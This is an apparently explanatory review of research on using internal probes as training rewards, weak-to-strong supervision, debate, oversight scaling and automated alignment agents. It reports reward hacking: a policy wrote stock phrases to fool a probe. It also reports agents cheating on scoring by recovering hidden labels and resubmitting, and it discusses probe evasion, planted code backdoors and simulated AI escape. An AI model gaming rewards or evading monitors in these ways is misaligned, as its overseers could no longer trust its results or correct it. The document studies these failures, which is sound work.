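During reinforcement learning, the program flags any claim that the second probe rates at least 70% likely to be unsupported. The model then makes 32 attempts to deal with the claim. A correction that the probe scores at 0.8 earns a reward of 0.8, provided that the original Gemma, acting as judge, finds it readable and specific. A retraction with the same score earns less, because the program subtracts a number λ and multiplies the result by 0.65. If λ is 0.1, the retraction earns 0.455. λ rises when retractions make up more than 40%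 of the attempts. Maintaining the claim earns nothing, and unreadable text earns −0.2.

The adjustment for retractions matters because retracting an error is an easier way to earn a reward than correcting it. After 60 steps, the model properly retracted about half of the errors the probes had caught but corrected fewer than 3%. By step 360, it retracted about 36% and corrected 17%. The researchers chose the balance between retractions and corrections themselves, since the probes measure only whether each attempt succeeded.

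RLFR also scales rewards differently from GRPO. It divides them by their spread across the whole batch instead of within each group, so it doesn't magnify tiny differences between similarly poor attempts.

### Why a frozen copy reads the text

A model could raise a probe's score by writing better corrections, or by changing how it represents bad ones so that the probe no longer detects them. To rule out the second, Prasad and colleagues give the policy's text to a frozen copy of the original Gemma and run the probes on the copy's activations. A change inside the policy can then affect the reward only if it changes the text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, an article that accompanies the paper, gives this as the reason the policy doesn't learn to evade the probes as training continues.

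Freezing the scorer doesn't prevent the policy from finding text that scores well for the wrong reasons, as Intuitor's run with a frozen scorer showed. RLFR needs other protections, such as checks for readable and specific text and a limit on length. It also has a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02. But the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 192 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's changes but didn't keep it close to the original model.

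The reward probes still worked after 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues had the trained model make 32 attempts at each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. The chosen attempts resolved 55.3% of the real errors when the probes read the trained model's own activations, and 55.5% when they read the original model's. Developers can therefore keep using the probes without also running the original model. The researchers acknowledge that more training might change this.

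### What makes up the 58%

The test used 999 new questions, and Gemini again decided which claims were unsupported. The paper's detailed results, averaged over three training runs, give these totals:

| | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| With corrections and retractions placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 |
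| After counting the errors these resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the first 10 points come from a change in how the model writes on its own. The average number of checkable claims per answer hardly changed, from 63.6 to 63.4, so the model didn't achieve this by making fewer claims.

The next 35 points require the probes to keep running while the model answers. When they flag a claim, the program has the model write a correction or retraction, places it directly after the claim, and lets the model continue. The rest of the answer contains fewer errors. This may be because the model avoids building on a mistake it has just withdrawn, or because its own corrections make it more careful.

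Much of this effect doesn't depend on training. Goodfire reports a 24.9-point reduction from this source when the original Gemma's own corrections were placed in the text. With only the two detection probes running and one attempt at each flagged claim, the untrained model achieved an overall reduction of about 31%, more than half of the headline figure.

The last 13 points are a net figure. In each answer, the corrections and retractions resolved about 3.1 errors but also changed about 0.9 claims that had been right. The reward encourages such mistakes because it gives no credit for standing by a claim. Before training, Gemma stood by 29 to 44% of the correct claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. Afterwards it stood by almost none, because it had learned to back down whenever a probe flagged something.

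The probes caught 56% of the errors, and the model fixed 58% of those, leaving about two-thirds of all errors unfixed. In roughly 3% of answers, a bad retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, when asked about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a detail and later claimed not to know the case. It then kept discussing the case and repeatedly retracting what it had written.

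Other abilities changed little. The largest drop among ten standard benchmarks was on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons.

A bigger concern is that Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and then marked the test answers under the same instructions. If it consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will learn the mistake, training will reward the policy for it, and the test will show the result as an improvement.

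### Cheaper supervision

If Gemini had scored every attempt with web search, the first 300 steps would have required about 9.8 million searches. At $35 per thousand, that comes to $344,064. The probes needed computing time worth about $3,818, which makes them about 90 times cheaper. (Goodfire's article puts the cost of the whole run lower still, at roughly $2,500.)

The comparison leaves out the cost of training the probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions to produce the data for the two reward probes. If each grading took one search, the grading would add about $23,000 at the same price. The probes would then be about 13 times cheaper over a single run, and the savings would grow if developers reused the probes in later runs.

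The probes therefore extend outside supervision to millions of new attempts with little compute. Gemini's verdicts, and the web pages behind them, set the standard of truth. A small probe can apply that standard only if Gemma's activations already contain much of the relevant information.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why Gemma doesn't use the information itself. The model may not reliably distinguish requests for facts from requests for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent confidence. Or the parts of the network that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that write it.

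Asking Gemma directly recovers less of this information. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model make 256 attempts at each flagged claim, then picked the best using either the probes or Gemma's own scores from 1 to 10. The probes' picks resolved 34% of the errors and Gemma's resolved 22%. This comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they had learned from Gemini's grades and Gemma's judging had not. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's scores made the model hallucinate more. Zhou's judge had a similar weakness, accepting wrong answers to problems it could solve.

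Fine-tuning is a better test of whether the probes add anything to the labels. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma directly on the data behind the two reward probes. Hallucinations fell by 39% when the detection probes were running and corrections were placed in the text, but without the probes, the fine-tuned model hallucinated as much as before. This was a single run, but it suggests the labels were more useful as the basis for a reward than as examples to imitate.

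### Smaller experiments

#### Toxic replies

RLFR's probes stayed accurate with the help of a frozen copy and several other safeguards. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested a simpler method on a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training. They trained linear probes to detect toxic replies, using labels from an existing text classifier. The model then wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and they used DPO to train it to prefer the reply with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest.

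Toxic replies fell from 23 in 100 to 14 with one probe and 15 with ten. They fell to 11 when the text classifier was used to choose the pairs. With only 100 test prompts and one training run per method, a difference of three or four replies could easily be chance. The classifier method also had an advantage because the same classifier scored the test replies.

The probes remained good detectors of toxic replies after training. Their accuracy was measured with AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply higher than a random harmless one. Probes that had played no part in training scored 0.938 when the model was trained with another probe, but only 0.866 when it was trained with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer one reply over another helps preserve the features that distinguish them.

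A simpler possible explanation is that the policy could not try new replies during training and learn which ones the probe scored too highly. The original model wrote all the replies, and the probes scored them before training began. Fixed labels also made majority voting more stable in Shafayat and colleagues' runs.

#### Agreement between hidden states and an outside score

*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CRAFT, a method for training reasoning models to avoid harmful content in their reasoning as well as in their final answers. CRAFT first trains a small network to estimate safety from the model's activations at the end of its reasoning. The training labels marked reasoning as safe, unsafe or in need of a rethink, and came from a model's own evaluation and a check by Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier.

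One part of CRAFT's reward compares this estimate with an outside evaluator's score for the final answer:

agreement reward = 1 − |hidden-state estimate − outside score|

If the estimate is 0.2 and the outside score is 0.95, the reward is 0.25. The low reward is meant to catch a model that reasons through something harmful and then refuses. But if both numbers are 0.1, which indicates danger, the reward is still 1. CRAFT therefore adds a reward for a safe final answer and another for hidden states close to those of safe reasoning.

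The researchers tested CRAFT on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, repeating each experiment three times. The average harm score across reasoning and answers fell from 0.524 to 0.099 on the smaller model and from 0.567 to 0.062 on the larger one. The best rival method scored 0.130 and 0.084, respectively. Without the agreement reward, the smaller model's score fell only to 0.371. Average scores in mathematics and coding rose slightly.

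These effects are much larger than those in the toxicity study, and the models are bigger. But the reward for safe answers used the StrongReject score, which the test also used to measure safe answers. Another model, GPT-4o, rated the reasoning, so that part of the result is more independent.

Luo and colleagues also offer a proof that the agreement reward prevents a model from having an unsafe hidden state behind a safe answer. The proof assumes that training can shift the hidden state slightly without changing the output. But then a model could also make the two scores agree by changing its hidden state without changing its reasoning. CRAFT takes the hidden state from the policy itself, so it lacks the protection that RLFR gets from a frozen copy. The ratings of the reasoning are therefore better evidence than the proof.

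#### A nearly perfect probe that ruined the model

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that He and colleagues used to study self-verification. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a program that checks the model's answers, then fitted a linear probe to the model's activations at the end of its reasoning. The probe ranked correct attempts above incorrect ones 98% of the time.

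The probe worked well for choosing among finished answers. The model's first attempt was right 54.9% of the time. When the model made 16 attempts and the probe picked one, accuracy rose to 67.0%.

The students then used the probe's score as the only reward for another 100 steps:

| Training step | Average probe score | Score from the checking program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
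| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

In a separate test, the accuracy of the model's first answer had fallen from 55.0% to 23.6%. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, it fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

The model had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted stock phrases such as "let me" and "step by step". Before training on the probe's score, responses with more of these phrases were more often correct (a correlation of 0.32). After the second run, every response contained at least three kinds of stock phrase, and the correlation had dropped to 0.03. In one puzzle, which was to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the model wrote that it would analyze the problem step by step and then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

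So a probe can be 98% accurate on a model's ordinary responses and still be a very poor reward. That accuracy was measured on text the model wrote before it was trained to score well on the probe. Confidence rewards led to a similar collapse in mathematics, but this probe had learned from correct labels, and that evidently didn't prevent the collapse.

Multiplying the probe's score by the checking program's score prevented the collapse, mainly because the answer check limited the reward for a wrong answer to at most 0.1, however high the probe's score. Accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training with the checking program alone, but the students found that this difference could be due to chance after accounting for repeated attempts at the same puzzles.

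They also report that the probe's direction in the activations began to influence the model's answers. After training, pushing the activations in that direction gave accuracy 8 percentage points higher than pushing them in a random direction. The difference is only about eight answers in a test of 97, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment.

#### Why RLFR held up

The student project used the smallest model of these studies, with about one twenty-fourth as many parameters as RLFR's, and the students didn't repeat the reward experiment on their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Still, the collapse was too large to be noise and occurred from both starting points. It is good evidence that this failure can happen, but little evidence of how often it would happen in larger models.

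Several differences could explain why RLFR didn't collapse. The students' probe also read a separate copy of the model, but the program reloaded that copy from the latest version in each round, so changes in the policy's weights could affect how the probe scored a given text. RLFR had more flexible probes, far more training data for them, and a judge that rejected vague or unreadable text. Its model could also earn a reward easily and honestly by withdrawing a claim it wasn't sure of. A small model that can't solve a Countdown puzzle has no such option, and producing text that looks like a solution may be easier.

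No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time. Running RLFR with the probes reading the policy's own activations would show how much the frozen copy contributes.

### The dispute over training on internals

Developers want to read a model's activations to find out whether it is misbehaving in ways that its output doesn't reveal. The main objection to using probes as rewards is that if developers also reward the model for a clean reading, a clean reading may no longer be good evidence that the model is behaving well.

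*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known versions of this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes thoughts more aligned and partly makes unaligned thoughts harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such readings "the Most Forbidden Technique". His rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on how it reached that output or on the tools for analysing it, because developers need those tools to notice when something has gone wrong.

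Byrnes agrees with both of them about the straightforward version for language models, which he considers "almost definitely a very bad idea". He would make an exception if researchers came to understand models well enough to detect any bad thought, but he thinks this unlikely.

He defends research on a different design, inspired by the human brain. People feel rewarded when they believe that a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward. In his account, this reward changes what a person wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs that produced it, so it gives the brain no direct incentive to corrupt its reading of those beliefs. Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires, so the example doesn't justify training them on probes today.

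The researchers who have tried it think that the danger depends on how the training works. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the update from one response is proportional to

A · gradient of ln policy(response)

where A is the advantage. The probe's score affects only A, which is a single number. The update makes the response more or less likely, but contains no instruction to alter the activations behind it. Goodfire emphasises that no gradient flows through its probes, so the policy learns to write text that scores well and not to produce activations that fool them.

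Wehner and Fritz also tried the more direct approach, adding the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss during fine-tuning on toxic comments:

loss = ordinary language-modelling loss + λ · probability of toxicity

Here the gradient does pass through the probe and into the activations. The training probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, while newly trained probes reached 0.973. The model had apparently moved away from what the original probe measured, but toxicity was still easy to detect in its activations. Toxic replies also remained common, at 35 in 100, compared with 38 after ordinary fine-tuning.

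Keeping gradients out of the probe isn't enough by itself. Yeung and Ramaswamy's training also treated the probe's score as a single number, and performance still collapsed. Byrnes added a similar warning to his own proposal in February 2026, writing that if a model happens to deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect, the reward will make it more likely to do so again.

The choice of probe also matters. Wehner and Fritz cite experiments in which models learned to evade some kinds of probe but not others. They conclude that training on probes can be viable for some methods, particularly if developers can train new probes afterwards. They also call for tests on behaviour such as deception.

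Both sides have a point, and which is right depends largely on whether developers can check the model's behavior without the probes. They can for hallucinations, because anyone can look up a claim about a court case, and a policy that evaded the probes would still fail a fact-check. Outputs reveal much less about whether a model is being deceptive. Probes would add the most information there, but it would also be hardest to notice that training had made them unreliable. Developers could keep some probes out of training as a check, but this works only if those probes don't share the weaknesses of the ones used as rewards.

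The same reasoning applies to the chain of thought, a reasoning model's written working. People and programs can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. If the text counts towards the reward, a model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The graders therefore don't reward the reasoning for looking acceptable, though it can still change as the model learns to give better answers.

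CRAFT takes the opposite approach by rewarding hidden states associated with safe reasoning. After training, GPT-4o rated the model's reasoning as safer. But because the reward depended on the reasoning, reasoning that looks safe is weaker evidence that the model is safe than it would be if the reasoning had played no part in the reward.

### What people still supplied

In RLFR, people decided that a false claim justified interrupting an answer, and that corrections were preferable to retractions in a ratio of 60 to 40. They also decided to give no reward for standing by a claim, which turned out to have a drawback. They wrote Gemini's instructions on what counts as a claim, what counts as support and when a correction has succeeded. People also produced most of the web pages that Gemini consulted.

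Luo and colleagues trained on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones because they found that training on safety data alone led to over-refusal.

At the end of Yeung and Ramaswamy's run, the average probe score was 0.99, although most answers were wrong. They could see the failure because they had kept running a program that checked answers against the rules of Countdown, even though it no longer affected the reward.

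Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 randomly chosen verdicts, roughly one in 10,000 of the labels, by repeating Gemini's web searches by hand. A sample that size will reveal a common kind of error, but more likely than not it would miss one that affects a single label in a thousand.

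## Weak human supervision of stronger models

Probes like RLFR's save money when correct labels are expensive, but they don't help when people can't produce correct labels at all.

Research on scalable oversight tries to solve this problem while keeping people involved in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's experiments, people who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided. This suggests that a limited supervisor can sometimes get good answers from a flawed assistant.

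Some methods train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels and rely on the model to generalize correctly even though some labels are wrong. Others, such as debate, try to improve the supervisor's judgement.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

To test either approach, researchers need a supervisor who is weaker than the model and correct answers to check the result against. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on these imperfect labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to get a ceiling for the student's performance.

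Their main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60% of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover nothing. The measure doesn't reflect the size of the gap, so accuracies of 60%, 61.2% and 62% also give 60% recovered. Calculating it requires correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three.

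The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. Their tasks were to answer yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets, find the best move in chess puzzles, and predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred (reward modelling).

| Tasks | Recovered with weak labels alone | Most successful remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | Median rose from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
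| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% at some small gaps | Intermediate models | Accuracy kept rising with student size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the responses | 10 to 20 points more |

The stronger student models nearly always beat their weaker supervisors, even though the training only rewarded them for matching the supervisors' labels. But the result was weakest on reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training from human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

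Bootstrapping, the remedy used for chess, replaces one large step in model size with several small ones. The weak model labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labels new puzzles for an even larger one. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on reward modelling, where small steps already had no advantage over large ones.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

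A strong model may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task people mean. This is also the hope behind unsupervised elicitation, but here the labels come from a separate supervisor.

Weak supervision works better when the student can't learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this with small classifiers trained on a model's activations for science questions. The student hardly improved on the supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, but it became much more accurate than its labels when the researchers replaced those errors with the same number of random ones. Wilson and colleagues found a similar difference between scattered and systematic errors in rewards.

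In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students. This encouraging result may not carry over to human supervisors. Language models learn from so much human writing that a very capable model could become good at predicting human mistakes. If people trained it on their own labels, it might learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one. The GPT-4 models had no comparable training in imitating small models.

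The results may also look too good because the models had probably read about similar tasks in human text. To reduce this problem, the researchers tested two vision models that had learned from images without labels. They trained classifiers built on these models with labels from AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. These classifiers reached 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, recovering 58% and 42% of the gap. A weak supervisor can therefore draw out abilities that a model didn't acquire by reading people's answers.

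Training for too long weakened the effect. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. On the language datasets, stopping at the best point would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end. Finding that point required correct answers, as it did with confidence rewards. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out data gave only about a third of that improvement.

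A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), reaches compatible conclusions. It attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and recommends using a well-calibrated weak model and not training the student for too long.

### Letting the student disagree

The auxiliary confidence loss, the remedy that worked best on the language datasets, combines the supervisor's labels with an internal signal. Let w be the weak supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes", and s the student's. The program rounds s to a firm answer ŝ, which is 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

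loss = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, ŝ)

CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probability matches the target. The first term pulls the student towards the supervisor's label and the second towards its own firm answer, with α setting the balance. The two terms are equivalent to one target:

target = (1 − α) · w + α · ŝ

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes only slightly less certain.

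At this value of α, a weak label can move the target at most 0.25 away from the student's firm answer, so the target always stays on the same side as that answer. The supervisor has most of its influence during the first fifth of training, while α rises from zero. After that, a weak label can still make the student less certain about an example, and the student may change its answer because of what it learns from other examples.

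The program sets the threshold so that exactly half of the examples in each batch count as "yes", which stops the student from drifting towards one answer for everything. This suited the datasets because the researchers had roughly balanced them. The adjustment made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few. Simpler confidence losses generally worked less well, and some failed on unbalanced data.

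The confidence loss helped most when the student was far more capable than its supervisor. With it, the student also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, and stopping training at the ideal point mattered less. But it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it could hurt when supervisor and student were close in ability.

The calculation above would be the same if the supervisor had been right and the student wrong. The student would still get a target of 0.825 for a false answer, so the loss can leave its confident errors uncorrected. Consistent with this concern, the method helped little, or did harm, on some datasets where larger models do worse than smaller ones even after training on correct labels. On such tasks, a stronger student's disagreement with its supervisor is weak evidence that the student is right.

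Confidence helped here because outside labels had first pointed the student towards the task. When confidence is the only reward, as in Intuitor, there are no outside labels to do this. The experiments trained the student for only two passes through fixed data, with early stopping, so they don't show how the combined method would hold up under hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

### Debate before a weaker judge

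In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed improving the supervisor's judgement by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human judge decides which has made the better case. A judge who couldn't find a flaw in an argument may recognise it once an opponent points it out.

The proposal included a theoretical result that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only polynomial-time calculations (*The Oversight Game*, 2025). PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if that takes an enormous amount of time. Polynomial time covers roughly what is practical to compute directly. The judge needs so little computation because the debaters narrow their dispute to a point small enough to check. In practice, however, debaters don't play optimally and judges make mistakes.

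Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges. The tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics, coding, logic and problems that included images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer.

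*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports the same advantage across three sets of experiments from 2023 and 2024, with human and model judges. Many of the human judges' errors in consultancies arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a debating opponent would have a reason to bring up.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes it will be right only half the time. Debate could beat consultancy without beating a judge who answers alone, so Kenton and colleagues also included that comparison.

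Debate could also reward whichever side the judge favours, regardless of the evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) includes a format that swaps the two debaters' answers, so that researchers can separate the strength of an answer from the advantage of speaking first.

The choice of judge may matter more than these experiments assumed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. The researchers controlled for judges who might already know the answer, so they could attribute any improvement to the debate. Debate led people to correct their judgements but did not do the same for weaker models. Judges who were unsure at the start benefited more, and judgements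 they made with high confidence after the debate were more reliable.

If this finding holds up, experiments with model judges may underestimate how much debate can help human judges. Developers would also find it harder to save money by replacing the human judge with a cheap model, which they would need to do if they wanted millions of verdicts for training.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate for this purpose. The judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict becomes a reward label. Going by its title, the result was favourable. The two papers needn't conflict, because judging a proposed answer is a different task from revising a belief one already holds. But accurate labels at the start are not enough, because the judge also has to stay reliable during training, and Zhou's became much less reliable once a policy had trained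 on its verdicts.

### When the system outgrows its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and rated models in each role with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

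p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_system − R_overseer)/400))

where R is a player's rating in that game. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. At a disadvantage of 200 points it wins 24% of the time, and at 400 points 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers. General ability helps more in some games than in others, so a 400-point gap in Arena score can mean a larger or smaller gap in game ratings.

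| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, but it is less than two percentage points better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds 50% of the time. In the other games, an overseer acting at random almost never wins, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

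How each game's results change with ability is more informative. In debates on TruthfulQA, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge. On another dataset, BoolQ, the ability of the judge or debater made little difference. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer because stronger attackers produced working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

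#### Overseeing in steps

The estimates in the table already assume that developers use the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides have equal general ability, and that general ability helps both roles equally. If the target system is 400 points more capable than the overseer, the advantage disappears and direct oversight succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model, oversight takes two steps, and the overseer in each has a 200-point advantage. Each step succeeds about 76% of the time, and both succeed about 58% of the time. With three steps, each succeeds about 82% of the time, but all three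 succeed only about 56% of the time. Adding steps makes each one more likely to succeed, but beyond a certain number it lowers the chance that they all do.

This calculation treats the steps as independent, but an error that one model passes to the next could make later failures more likely. Engels and colleagues also prompted the models to be deceptive, and their debates assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other. Two advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. The percentages are therefore rough, but in all four games oversight generally became less likely to succeed as the system's lead over its overseer grew.

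### Automated alignment researchers

By 2026, researchers were also using AI to develop training methods. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that fine-tunes models, with little human intervention, to reduce failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In April, Anthropic announced a team of Claude agents that work on weak-to-strong training (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026).

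*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the experiment behind the announcement. A chat model with half a billion parameters labelled the better response in each pair, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned from the labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The agents had a large advantage in effort, since they worked for 800 hours in total and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

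Several of the agents' methods relied on internal signals. One that recovered 93% used a CCS probe. The agent took the side of the probe that agreed with most of the weak labels to mean "true". It then adjusted the model to make its predictions confident, and consistent when the two responses were swapped. As with the confidence loss, the method took its direction from weak outside labels and used internal signals to refine the answer.

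The researchers scored the agents' predictions against correct labels for held-out data, and had removed those labels from the agents' workspace. Some agents recovered labels anyway by changing the prediction for a single test example, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to find out which were correct, bypassing the weak supervisor. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

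Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on other tasks. The best one worked in both mathematics and coding, the other only in mathematics. They also adapted a high-scoring method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The 97% is a strong result, but it comes from one dataset and two small models, so it doesn't establish a general solution.

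#### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave similar agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, the broader job of reducing ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents had to devise training methods that ran in about 30 minutes on one processor and did not copy a stronger model's behaviour. About three quarters of the methods used the target model's own responses as training material.

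A separate program scored each trained model on three to five public benchmarks for the failure in question. For each benchmark, it calculated how far the method had moved the model from its untrained score toward a perfect score, as a fraction of the total gap. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60% but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent couldn't succeed while neglecting one benchmark.

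The researchers added several outside checks:

- The program rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
- For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.
- Petri, an automated auditing tool, tested the models in conversations of up to five turns.
- Monitors read the agents' code before training and their full records afterwards.

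For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also improved Petri scores in almost every case and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that people worked on. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The comparison does suggest that automated trial and error can produce useful methods cheaply, since an agent cost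 about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Its best method used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was optimising against.

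The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the reported results came from those 39. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. The low rate is reassuring about these agents, but they weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### How little human input can suffice, and where checking ends

These experiments show that people don't need to label every example correctly, or even know how to fix a problem. If a model already has the relevant ability, a weak supervisor's labels can draw out much of it. If there are good tests for a failure, agents can search for a fix with little human guidance. In Chen and colleagues' study, starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, though in the April experiment, assigning each agent a different broad direction helped.

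Correct labels are much harder to do without in evaluation than in training. Researchers could calculate that a student had recovered 80% of a gap only because they had a model trained on the right answers. On a task that no one can check, they couldn't calculate this share, and a student that had learned its supervisor's mistakes might look just as successful.

One possible way to supervise a model on problems people can't check is to train and test it on easier ones they can check, and hope that the results carry over. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language datasets, large models trained on easy examples often did well. Success on easy cases is therefore some evidence about harder ones, but how much depends on the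 task.

More ambitiously, Wen and colleagues hope that agents can use tasks with known answers to find a general method for weak-to-strong training, which developers could then apply to tasks without known answers. This would work only if the method didn't depend on features of the tasks used to develop it. One method's failure on coding and the negligible gain with Claude Sonnet 4 are reasons for caution.

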